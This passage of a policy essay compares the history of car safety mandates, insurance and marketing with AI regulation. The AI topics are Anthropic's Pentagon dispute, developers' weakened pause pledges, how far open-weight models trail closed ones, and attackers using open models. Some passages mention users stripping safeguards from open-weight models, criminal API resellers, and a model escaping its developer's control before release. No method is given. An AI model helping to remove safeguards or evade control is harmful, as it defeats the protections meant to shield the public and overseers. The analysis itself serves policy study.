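Bulk buyers can give a rating more force than individual customers do. In 2012 the mining company BHP began requiring five stars for the light vehicles it bought and for those its contractors used on its sites. Paine points out that the stars took pedestrian protection into account, so BHP was demanding that as well. Van Ratingen, the head of Euro NCAP, has cited a Danish tax incentive for safer cars and the Swedish government's purchasing policy as examples for other countries to follow. These buyers had reasons to care about people outside the vehicle, since a mining company is responsible for workers who walk around its sites and a government for everyone on its roads.

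Large organisations buy a great deal of AI, which favours this approach. Arbel's proposed preference in federal purchasing would use it, and a government could require good results on misuse tests that ordinary customers ignore. But a government may also penalise a developer for keeping limits that the developer regards as safety measures. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

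Insurers could do for AI what they did for cars, and a few have started trying. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has written a safety standard for AI agents and offers insurance to companies whose products pass its audits. But in November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from some of their liability policies.

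Liability insurance can give buyers a reason to care about harm to other people, because the insurer pays for those injuries and can charge careless customers more. Car insurers could judge the value of a stronger frame from millions of past claims. AI insurers can collect similar records for common failures, such as a customer service agent that promises refunds it should not. But they have no past claims to use in pricing an AI catastrophe, and a large enough one could bankrupt both the developer and its insurer, so neither would expect to pay for all the damage. For harms on that scale, a premium would give a developer too little reason to be careful, even if the insurer based it on an excellent rating.

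## Companies that adopt safety early and sell on it

Some companies have adopted safety equipment before any law or large customer required it, hoping buyers would pay for it. Several carmakers tried this between 1956 and 1990, with mixed results. Seat belts and airbags reached every new car only after governments required them. Among AI developers, Anthropic has done the most to sell itself as the safe choice. Its dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 showed how consumers respond when a company gives up business on principle.

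### Ford, Volvo and General Motors

Ford built its advertising for the 1956 model year around a safety package called Lifeguard Design. Every car came with a recessed steering wheel and stronger door latches. Buyers could add padding for the dashboard and sun visors for $18, or the padding and two front seat belts for $27, according to *1956 Ford & Meteor Brochures Facts Stats Archives*. The campaign did not raise sales, and many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to The Henry Ford museum's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*.

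That conclusion was harsher than the evidence supports. According to Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, Ford neither gained nor lost sales against Chevrolet in 1956 or the following years, and it kept the package until at least 1959. Only 20% of 1956 Fords had seat belts, but Curbside Classic's *1956 Ford Customline* attributes this to a supplier that could not keep up with Ford's orders. Most buyers seem to have been indifferent to the campaign rather than put off by it.

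Volvo made the three-point belt standard in its Nordic markets in 1959, and in the United States and elsewhere in 1963. It also let every other carmaker use the patent immediately. Volvo admits in its history of the belt that customers resisted at first, because older belts had protected people poorly and felt awkward. Before the worldwide launch, the company tested its belt against all the others available, so it had results to show sceptics.

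Belts spread quickly in Sweden, where more than three quarters of new cars had them by 1961, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, an account by the German patent office (DPMA). Some of those cars were Volvos, but the figure suggests that a respected company can change its home market without a mandate. Volvo's reputation and the free patent had much less effect abroad. West Germany made belts compulsory in new cars only in 1974, and about 60% of people wore them until August 1984, when a fine of 40 marks raised the share above 90%. American drivers in the late 1970s wore belts 10% to 15% of the time, according to *Passive Restraint Systems*, part of a 1982 paper from the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress.

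In 1970, General Motors told the government that it would offer airbags as an option at first and put them in all its cars by 1975. By 1973, it had cut its planned output of airbag-equipped cars for the 1974 and 1975 model years from 1 million to 150,000. It built about 10,000 over three model years, all of them large cars, before it stopped making them.

GM blamed weak demand, but it had done little to promote airbags. In 1976 the *Wall Street Journal* found that many GM dealers knew little about airbags, rarely mentioned them and often talked interested customers out of buying them. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) reports both this finding and GM's own account of its marketing, which consisted of a ten-minute film for dealers, a full-page newspaper advertisement and a price below cost. An executive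 had put that price at about $200, according to MotorBiscuit. GM's own research at the time found that many buyers considered airbags desirable. *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (Booz, Allen and Hamilton, 1983), commissioned by NHTSA, concluded that sellers would first have to calm buyers' fears and doubts about airbags.

GM may not have much wanted its airbags to succeed. The Office of Technology Assessment found that carmakers offered to introduce airbags or automatic belts whenever the government proposed to require them, and scaled back their offers whenever the rule was in trouble. GM left the airbag market after a court overturned one such rule. AI developers made their voluntary promises to the White House while Congress was considering several serious bills. The airbag record gives some reason to expect developers to scale back those promises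 if the bills fail.

### Why Chrysler succeeded with the airbag

Chrysler announced in 1988 that it would fit driver airbags to all its new cars by 1990. Its chief executive, Lee Iacocca, had fought an airbag rule in the 1970s as president of Ford, but he now appeared in television commercials with people who had survived crashes in Chryslers. Mercedes-Benz had already advertised airbags in the mid-1980s, with slow-motion film of crash tests. Abeles and colleagues believe that both companies' reputations gained substantially, though they don't separate the effect of airbags on sales from that of other factors.

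Price does not explain why these campaigns did better than the earlier ones, since Ford's belts were cheap in 1956 and GM sold its airbags at a loss. An existing reputation for safety probably helped Mercedes and Volvo, but Chrysler had none. Timing mattered more. The director of Ford's safety office said in 1989 that the company's market studies had shown safety becoming more important to buyers over the previous three years.

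The way companies offered the equipment also mattered. Volvo and Chrysler made it standard, so buyers did not have to ask for it and dealers could not talk them out of it. GM's airbags and Ford's early belts were options. Buyers also could not see an airbag work in a showroom, a problem the commercials solved. There are too few cases to tell how much each factor contributed.

Like Volvo, AI developers already include safety measures in the product, such as filters and alignment training, and most customers can't decline them. These measures are harder to advertise than Volvo's. Customers notice a filter mainly when it blocks their request, and when it stops an attack, nobody can point to a survivor to feature in a commercial.

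Chrysler was also responding partly to a federal rule. By the 1990 model year, the rule required every new passenger car to have either airbags or self-fastening belts, and Chrysler chose airbags, the more expensive option. That year about 6 million new cars had self-fastening belts and 2.3 million, or a quarter of those sold, had a driver airbag.

### How one company's choice becomes an industry norm

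Rivals may copy a safety feature because it sells, but the airbag is not a clear example. The share of new cars with a driver airbag rose to about 80% by 1994, shortly before the law required airbags in all of them, but Congress had passed that law in 1991, so carmakers knew the requirement was coming. Ford also fitted more driver airbags than Chrysler in 1990, about 770,000 to 654,000, so it is hard to describe Ford as an imitator. The flexible rule and buyers' growing interest probably reinforced each other.

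A company can also support a mandate that burdens its rivals more than itself. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and the standard example is the chemical company DuPont, which came to support limits on CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains why. In the mid-1970s, when scientists first warned that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, DuPont owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious danger, but meanwhile it argued for delay, saying that the industries involved employed more than 200,000 Americans.

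The United States banned most CFCs in spray cans, but European governments did not. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban. This left their factories with too much capacity, so CFC prices did not rise faster than inflation for more than a decade. DuPont's chemists had identified substitutes by the late 1970s, but customers would not pay for them while CFCs were on sale, and the company stopped funding the research.

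The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 changed DuPont's position, because strict American limits now looked inevitable. International limits would bind European producers too, and would create a market for substitutes that DuPont expected to sell at five to ten times the price of CFCs. Only a few large companies had the skill and capital to make these substitutes. Coolant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, so buyers would hardly notice the higher price. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for limits on world production.

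DuPont still wanted a slow phase-out, over 20 to 30 years rather than the ten the EPA favoured. On 4 March 1988 its chairman wrote to senators that the evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions" (quoted in *Du Pont*, a hostile case study). Less than three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether. A DuPont manager later explained that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle" (MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*).

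DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies, its most profitable remaining CFC customers, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to avoid cleaning them at all. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and scheduled a ban on one of the main substitutes. The Intercept (2018) reports that Chemours, a DuPont spinoff, asked the EPA in 2017 to protect its investments in new coolants, and was particularly worried about competition from natural ones such as propane and ammonia. A government that enlists a company this way gets a powerful ally, but the company may later oppose cheaper or cleaner alternatives.

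### What developers have wanted from AI bills

If AI developers followed DuPont's logic, they would support bills that cost them less than they cost their rivals, or that created demand for something they sell. Their record only partly fits this. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made many of them, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk also backed it, though his company xAI has since received an F for safety from the Future of Life Institute. A company with weak safety practices would normally have more to lose from such a bill, so Musk probably had reasons other than commercial advantage, such as his long-standing worries about AI or his quarrel with OpenAI.

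Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The law would have done little to disadvantage Anthropic's main rivals, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta already published safety frameworks, and it exempts smaller developers from its heaviest duties. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the European code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. This was closer to DuPont's approach, since OpenAI had agreed to sign the European code and Meta had refused.

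David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to obtain favourable regulation. The accusation is more plausible for the stricter rule that Dario Amodei has since proposed, which would let governments block powerful models whose makers had not improved safety enough. A developer that led in alignment and security could continue while its rivals waited. But DuPont already had promising substitutes when it changed sides, and no developer has an equivalent for alignment. The best grade any company received for preparing to control very advanced AI was a D+, so Anthropic could easily fail the test it is asking for. A company trying only to hurt its rivals would do better to propose a narrow mandate for something it already does cheaply, such as filtering.

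### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it lost the contract on 27 February 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products within six months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the boycott of ChatGPT that followed.

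Users responded immediately, according to estimates from the app-data company Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before. Claude's US downloads grew 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on Saturday, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Its app subscription revenue rose 28% on Friday and 25% on Saturday.

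These percentages make the change look larger than it was. ChatGPT had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude, and ChatGPT's daily American users fell only 2% from the previous week. Claude had also been climbing the App Store rankings before the dispute. It ranked 124th on 28 January and rose sharply in February, when Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking the introduction of ads in ChatGPT.

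Claude's lead in the App Store lasted little more than a week. ChatGPT was first again by 9 March, according to TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs OpenAI App Store war* (2026). But many of the new users seem to have stayed. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) shows Claude's share of daily users among the seven largest chatbot apps rising from about 4% in February to 10% in March. Apptopia reported a month later that Claude's share of the American market had risen from 1.5% in January to 13.1% by April, while ChatGPT's had fallen from 45.3% to 38.1%.

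The dispute can't explain all of that. ChatGPT had been losing share for months before it, and Claude's share continued to grow in April, well after news coverage had faded. Particle.news' *ChatGPT Loses Majority Share as Gemini and Claude Close the Gap* relays a later Sensor Tower report that links the rise in ChatGPT uninstalls to short-term gains for Claude and puts Claude at 10.3% of the world market at the end of May. It seems that the refusal introduced Claude to many people who had not tried it, and that they stayed because they liked it.

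Users were also reacting to something other than alignment. Anthropic's limits concerned what a customer may do with Claude, whereas alignment concerns whether the model behaves as its developer intends. A developer could sell a model to the Pentagon with or without such limits, however well aligned the model was. Users also weren't simply rewarding the company with the stricter limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its contract contained the same core restrictions Anthropic had demanded. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that some of the people leaving ChatGPT gave a political reason, pointing to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a group supporting Trump.

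Anthropic still faced consequences for its refusal months later. A federal judge in California struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting in August (Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). But the government had also used a second legal rule, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work. The majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to block uses that the department considered authorised (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). An AI developer's safety measures can restrict what a customer does, and a powerful customer may punish the developer for that. Volvo never faced this problem, because adding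 a seat belt to a car does not restrict where the customer may drive.

### Whether businesses pay for safety

Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses, so why businesses choose Claude matters more to it than an App Store ranking. Gioino (2026) writes in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* that the company's emphasis on safety has assured corporate buyers that its models are less risky. That is plausible, because a bank or hospital suffers when a model leaks data or invents facts. But the article offers no sales data to support the claim, and Axios attributes Claude's rapid adoption by businesses to several product launches.

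Price is another possible explanation. TBPN Digest cites an analysis by Cursor, which sells a competing programming tool, that a $200 subscription to Anthropic's Claude Code could give a customer $5,000 worth of computing. Cursor has an interest in portraying its rival's prices as unsustainable, but even if the true figure is much smaller, customers do not need a safety reason to buy a good, heavily subsidized product.

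Duong and Scott could separate reputation from quality in cars because the award criteria changed. The Pentagon dispute offers a rough equivalent for AI consumers. Claude was much the same product on Saturday as it had been on Thursday, so most of the jump in downloads must have come from the news. No comparable evidence exists for business customers, who take months to choose a supplier and sign contracts. A researcher could look for it by comparing companies' spending on AI before and after a published safety failure, or by asking buyers to choose between hypothetical models that differ only in price, ability and safety record. Until someone does, Anthropic's commercial success is weak evidence that safety increases sales.

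### Why airlines don't advertise safety

Airlines have largely stopped competing on safety in public. By the 1930s, Gioino recounts, their advertisements avoided mountains, night flights, open water and maintenance work, because these might make readers think of a crash. Pan Am broke the custom in the 1980s by reassuring passengers worried about hijackings and bombs. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. An aviation security expert quoted in the article says this persuaded the industry to give up the word "safe" for good.

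Gioino thinks Anthropic is making the same mistake, because a company that keeps promising to be the safe one reminds the public that the whole industry may be dangerous. One of Anthropic's television commercials showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman said he thought it was satire. Gioino's evidence is polls showing that Americans distrust AI, but the polls do not show that Anthropic's advertising caused the distrust. Amodei blames it on the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it has promised.

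Airlines that never mention safety still fly very safely, because regulators hold them all to common standards and pilots report near misses to a system that serves the whole industry. Passengers can take safety for granted and choose by price and schedule. An AI developer's silence about safety would be a worse sign, because the law sets no common standard for how models behave. Still, the airline example suggests that companies can share warnings more easily when none of them competes on safety.

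### The weakened promises to pause

A promise to stop development is the most expensive one an AI developer can make. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated from their pledges to pause, which reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Axios adds that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, but the changes are plain from the companies' own policies.

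Competition figures in the reasons that three of the companies have given:

- OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the decision publicly and remain more protective than the rival.
- Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 made adoption of some protections depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because such protections do much less good if only one company applies them.
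- Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone. The new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic judges that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

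These reasons are self-serving but may still be right. A carmaker that fitted airbags before its rivals protected its own customers whatever the rivals did, but a developer that pauses alone may protect nobody if another company builds an equally dangerous system a few months later. The public benefit of moving early is therefore much less certain in AI than in cars, and the commercial penalty may be larger.

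Anthropic published its weaker policy three days before it lost the Pentagon contract. Over the following weekend its app reached first place, largely because people admired its principles. The download figures give no sign that many of the new customers knew it had just given up its strongest safety promise. Consumers rewarded a refusal that was simple, public and politically charged, and they can hardly be expected to follow revisions to a long technical policy. A company that responds to such incentives will take more care over the stands its customers can see than over its rules for when to stop training.

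Developers still accept smaller sacrifices on their own, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay and OpenAI with the model it shelved. Before agreeing to a longer pause, they want assurance that competitors will pause too. DuPont wanted similar assurance about European producers before it supported the Montreal Protocol, and the treaty provided it. AI developers have no such treaty. If each will pause only when the others do, none may pause, even if all are sincerely willing.

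## Competitors a mandate does not reach, including open-weight models

A carmaker that meets a federal safety standard knows that its rivals have to meet it too, because US law forbids anyone to sell or import a new car that does not comply, whether it was made in Michigan or Japan. A foreign car built to other rules generally cannot enter the country until it is 25 years old. No seller can therefore undercut its rivals by leaving out a required part. A law can give AI developers the same assurance only if it covers most of their rivals.

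### What uncovered rivals cost a company that complies

Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 cars a year at a profit of $1,000 each, and loses 5% of its customers for each $100 its price rises relative to the average rival's. A new rule requires a part that costs $200, and every company under the rule raises its prices by $200. If companies outside the rule hold a share u of the rivals' sales, the average rival's price rises by only $200 × (1 − u). The carmaker's price therefore rises by $200 × u more than the average rival's, and it loses 10% × u of its customers.

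| Share of rivals' sales outside the rule | Price disadvantage | Cars lost per year | Profit lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 0 | $0 |
| 10% | $20 | 1,000 | $1 million |
| 50% | $100 | 5,000 | $5 million |
| 100% | $200 | 10,000 | $10 million |

The bottom row shows a company that installs the part by choice when no other company does. The top row leaves out the few people who stop buying cars because every price has gone up. Losses in the middle rows would also grow over time, because departing customers go to uncovered companies and increase those companies' market share.

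Gaps in a mandate's coverage also reduce the public's protection, but in a different way for AI than for cars. A seat belt protects the people in the car that has it, so a rule covering 90% of new cars delivers roughly 90% of the benefit. But someone who wants help with a cyberattack can choose which AI model to use. If nine services in ten refuse, the attacker can go to the tenth, provided its model is good enough. How much a misuse rule protects the public therefore depends less on the share of the market it covers than on the ability of the best model outside it.

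### Cars with fewer safety features abroad

Car mandates have always had a geographic limit, and the US law exempts cars made only for export. In October 2016 Global NCAP, a charity that promotes crash testing worldwide, and the US insurers' institute crashed two Nissan saloons, both built in Mexico, into each other at a combined speed of about 129 kilometres an hour. One was a Versa, the cheapest saloon Nissan sold in the United States. The other was a Tsuru, the cheapest it sold in Mexico, a design from the early 1990s with no airbags. Dummy readings indicated that the Tsuru's driver would probably have died and the Versa's would have survived.

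Global NCAP's Latin American partner had already given the Tsuru zero stars in 2013, and Nissan kept selling it. The day before the 2016 crash test, Nissan announced it would end production the following May. Mexico had published stricter equipment rules that year, so the publicity was probably not the only reason for the decision. Brazil had dealt with the same problem by law, requiring front airbags and antilock brakes in every new car from 2014.

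Mexico's weaker car safety rules did little to undermine the American ones. Nissan sold the Tsuru in Mexico but could not sell it in the United States, so the car took no customers from companies that complied with American standards, and its faults mostly hurt people in Mexico. An AI mandate may lack both protections, because a foreign developer can reach domestic customers without passing through customs, and its model can help someone harm people who have never used it.

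### Why borders matter less for AI

A government can sometimes block a foreign AI service, but it has much less power over a model that people can copy. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. But the company had published the weights of its R1 model a few days earlier, so people in Italy could still download the model and run it on their own machines, or use a copy that another company hosted.

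R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, or weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who releases a model openly permanently loses the power to watch for misuse of the copies other people hold, ban those users, repair a filter or withdraw the model. A company that keeps its weights private can still do all of these.

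A developer's ability to recall a model depends on whether it has released the weights. To replace Takata's airbag inflators, carmakers had to find the owners of the affected vehicles and persuade them to visit a garage. A developer that keeps its weights private has an easier task, since it can change or switch off the model for every user within hours. A developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but it has no list of owners and cannot make them install it, and the people most likely to misuse the old version have the least reason to replace it.

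Users can also remove many of the safeguards that a developer trains into an open-weight model. A driver can cut out a seat belt too, but that mainly endangers the people in the car. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. A mandate that every developer train its models to refuse dangerous requests could therefore work for closed models but be nearly useless for open ones, even if every developer obeyed it.

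*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed rapid spread as one of three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate, along with unexpected abilities and the difficulty of preventing misuse. It suggested that governments might license the release of such models and perhaps their development. Licensing development would also cover the period before a product goes on sale, which car law can safely leave unregulated.

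A prototype car on a private track endangers very few people, but an AI model can be writing software and running experiments for its developer months before release. If it escaped the company's control during that time, or a thief copied its weights, the public could be harmed before any sale, so a rule that applies only at release would come too late. California's SB 53 covers this period lightly, by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of their own assessments of the risk from internal use.

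### How far open-weight models trail

The best open-weight models were between three and seven months behind the best publicly available private ones in late 2026, depending on the ability measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in general ability by counting the days since a private model first matched an open model's score. The leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. When Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, it performed at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

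Other groups have used different measures. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. For hacking ability, AISI has its own tests and Epoch AI has a separate index, which Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | Ability measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
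|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (best American model) | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | 4 to 7 months |
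| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's earlier tests had put the gap in hacking ability at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July. I would not read the October figure as a sign that it has widened again, since the two organisations use different tests. All these figures count from the day a private model went on sale. Developers may have had the same abilities in-house for some time before that, as Raschka notes, so the gap between open models and the true frontier is probably larger.

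A lag in months can hide a large difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of task the best private models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months then means that they can handle tasks

2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74

times as long as the best open models can. If private models sped up and doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks about 2.8 times as long. Mozilla also finds open models doubling faster than private ones, every 3.9 months, which would close the gap in less than a year if both trends held. Mozilla campaigns for open software, and small changes in either trend would move that date a long way.

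An open model's general ability may be a poor guide to its hacking ability. In April 2026, two private models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat them. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July by British and American government testers, covers the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top US models averaged 76.2%. Yet Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at its release by Raschka's measure of general ability.

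The gap gives defenders time to prepare, because people with access to the best private models can find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities are available without safeguards. A mandate could shorten that time. If all American developers had to hold their next models back for six weeks and Moonshot did not slow down, a lead of 93 days would shrink to 51. But Moonshot might slow down too. Developers who are behind learn from the leaders' published methods and can train their own models on answers collected from better ones, so delaying the leaders probably delays the followers to some extent, though nobody has measured how much.

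An American rule against publishing weights could stop Amazon from releasing a successor to Ergo, but users would still have the Chinese models, which are about three months more advanced. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and declined to adopt one. A ban would also have had drawbacks, because open models let a hospital or a bank keep its data on its own machines and let outside researchers study how a model works.

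One developer outside the mandate's reach has voluntarily limited its model. Moonshot said on 24 October that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The best open model overall may therefore be less useful to hackers than you would expect from its overall score. This is the company's own account, and users who can modify the model may be able to restore some of the removed capability. Still, it counts against the assumption that a developer beyond the reach of Western law will always skip the precautions that the law requires.

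### What attackers were using in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to the NCSC's account in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were running software meant for testing an organisation's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models, including private ones, through the APIs that developers provide for other people's programs. One of these testing tools was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

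Price is part of the appeal of open-weight models. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at breaking into a simulated company network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models. At the developers' advertised prices, it would have cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far into the network, but an attacker with thousands of targets may still prefer it, because about seventy attempts would cost as much as one with Claude.

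The NCSC's account is good evidence that criminals use open models, and weaker evidence that open models have made new kinds of attack possible. The agency said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency did not say how many of the attackers used open models and how many used resellers, which matters for a mandate because a law could require private developers to check who their customers are and to look for resold accounts.

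Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

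### Concentrated computing power

Only a few companies can train a frontier model, so uncovered rivals are a smaller problem than one would expect from the number of AI companies. On the general index that Mozilla cites for 1 September 2026, private models held the top four places and open models the next four. A law that covered perhaps ten developers in two countries would cover almost every developer near the frontier. Car regulators have had to deal with many more manufacturers.

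Chinese developers will find it hard to overtake American ones if they remain short of computing power, even under a mandate that slows the Americans somewhat. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

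Developers of open-weight models need much less computing power to stay a few months behind the leading models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored slightly higher almost six months earlier, but Epoch AI estimates that its training took about eleven times as many operations, a figure it labels speculative. The computing threshold in California's SB 1047 was about seventeen times what Kimi K2.5 needed. A law with a similar threshold would not cover a strong open model like this one, wherever its developer was based.

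The largest open models are also hard to run, so most people use them through a hosting company. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026 one American host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for programmers had handled at the end of March.

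A government can regulate a company that hosts open-weight models like any other company within its borders. It could require the host to filter requests and answers, which would work even if someone had removed the model's own safeguards. It could also set rules for the banks, hospitals and public agencies that buy AI services, regardless of who trained the model. American policy has barely started on this. The Next Web notes that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities reportedly does not cover open models.

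Rules for hosts could restore much of the protection that a car mandate gives against ordinary commercial competition. An American developer would no longer lose business customers to a cheaper Chinese model with no filter, because the companies hosting that model would have to add one and pay for it. The rules would help less against misuse, because a criminal group could rent a few powerful computers, use a host in a country without such rules, or settle for a smaller model that runs on a single machine. I think the comparison with cars is weakest here, since a rule that covers 99% of AI use may still miss the people it was mainly meant to stop.

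### Whether a large market can set terms for foreign suppliers

Governments with large markets can influence companies they do not control. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect because companies often follow European Union rules worldwide. A company must meet the European standard to sell in Europe, and if making a second version for other markets would cost more than it saved, the company sells the European version everywhere.

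Arbel expects something similar from the United States. He concedes that American rules would have limited direct effect on foreign developers, but points out that Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers redesigned their products to qualify for American tax breaks for saving energy. His proposed tax credit for customers who buy certified AI would work the same way. A credit of 10% on each token would give a Chinese company a reason to seek certification, which American inspectors could not order it to do. Arbel gives no figures for how much foreign manufacturers changed the products they sold outside the United States, which is the part of the argument that matters most for harm that crosses borders.

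The effect Bradford describes can fail, as it did with Nissan's two saloons. Nissan built one to American standards and the other without airbags, in the same country at the same time, because leaving airbags out of the car for the Mexican market saved money. Bradford's argument applies only when making separate versions of a product for different markets is expensive.

Some AI precautions are harder than others to limit to one market. Training a frontier model takes months and a great deal of money, so a developer will usually train one and sell it everywhere. A European requirement that affected training would probably spread to other markets. But a company could switch a filter on for users in France and off for users elsewhere. Regulators can also forecast the cost of filters better than that of other precautions, so filter mandates may be the easiest to write and the least likely to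 spread.

A company can also leave a market. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models in the European Union because it could not predict how regulators would treat them. When it published the weights that September, the licence gave people and companies based there no rights to those models. Carmakers seldom give up a market of that size over a safety rule. AI developers might not stay out for long, but a company that publishes its weights for free has less revenue to lose by leaving than a carmaker does.

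### China's rules for its own developers

China also regulates its AI developers. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Many must pass a security assessment and register before they launch, which is closer to a licence than anything Congress has passed. The government also controls the country's internet connections and can block foreign services that do not comply, so China comes closer than most countries to being able to stop AI at the border as customs officers can stop cars.

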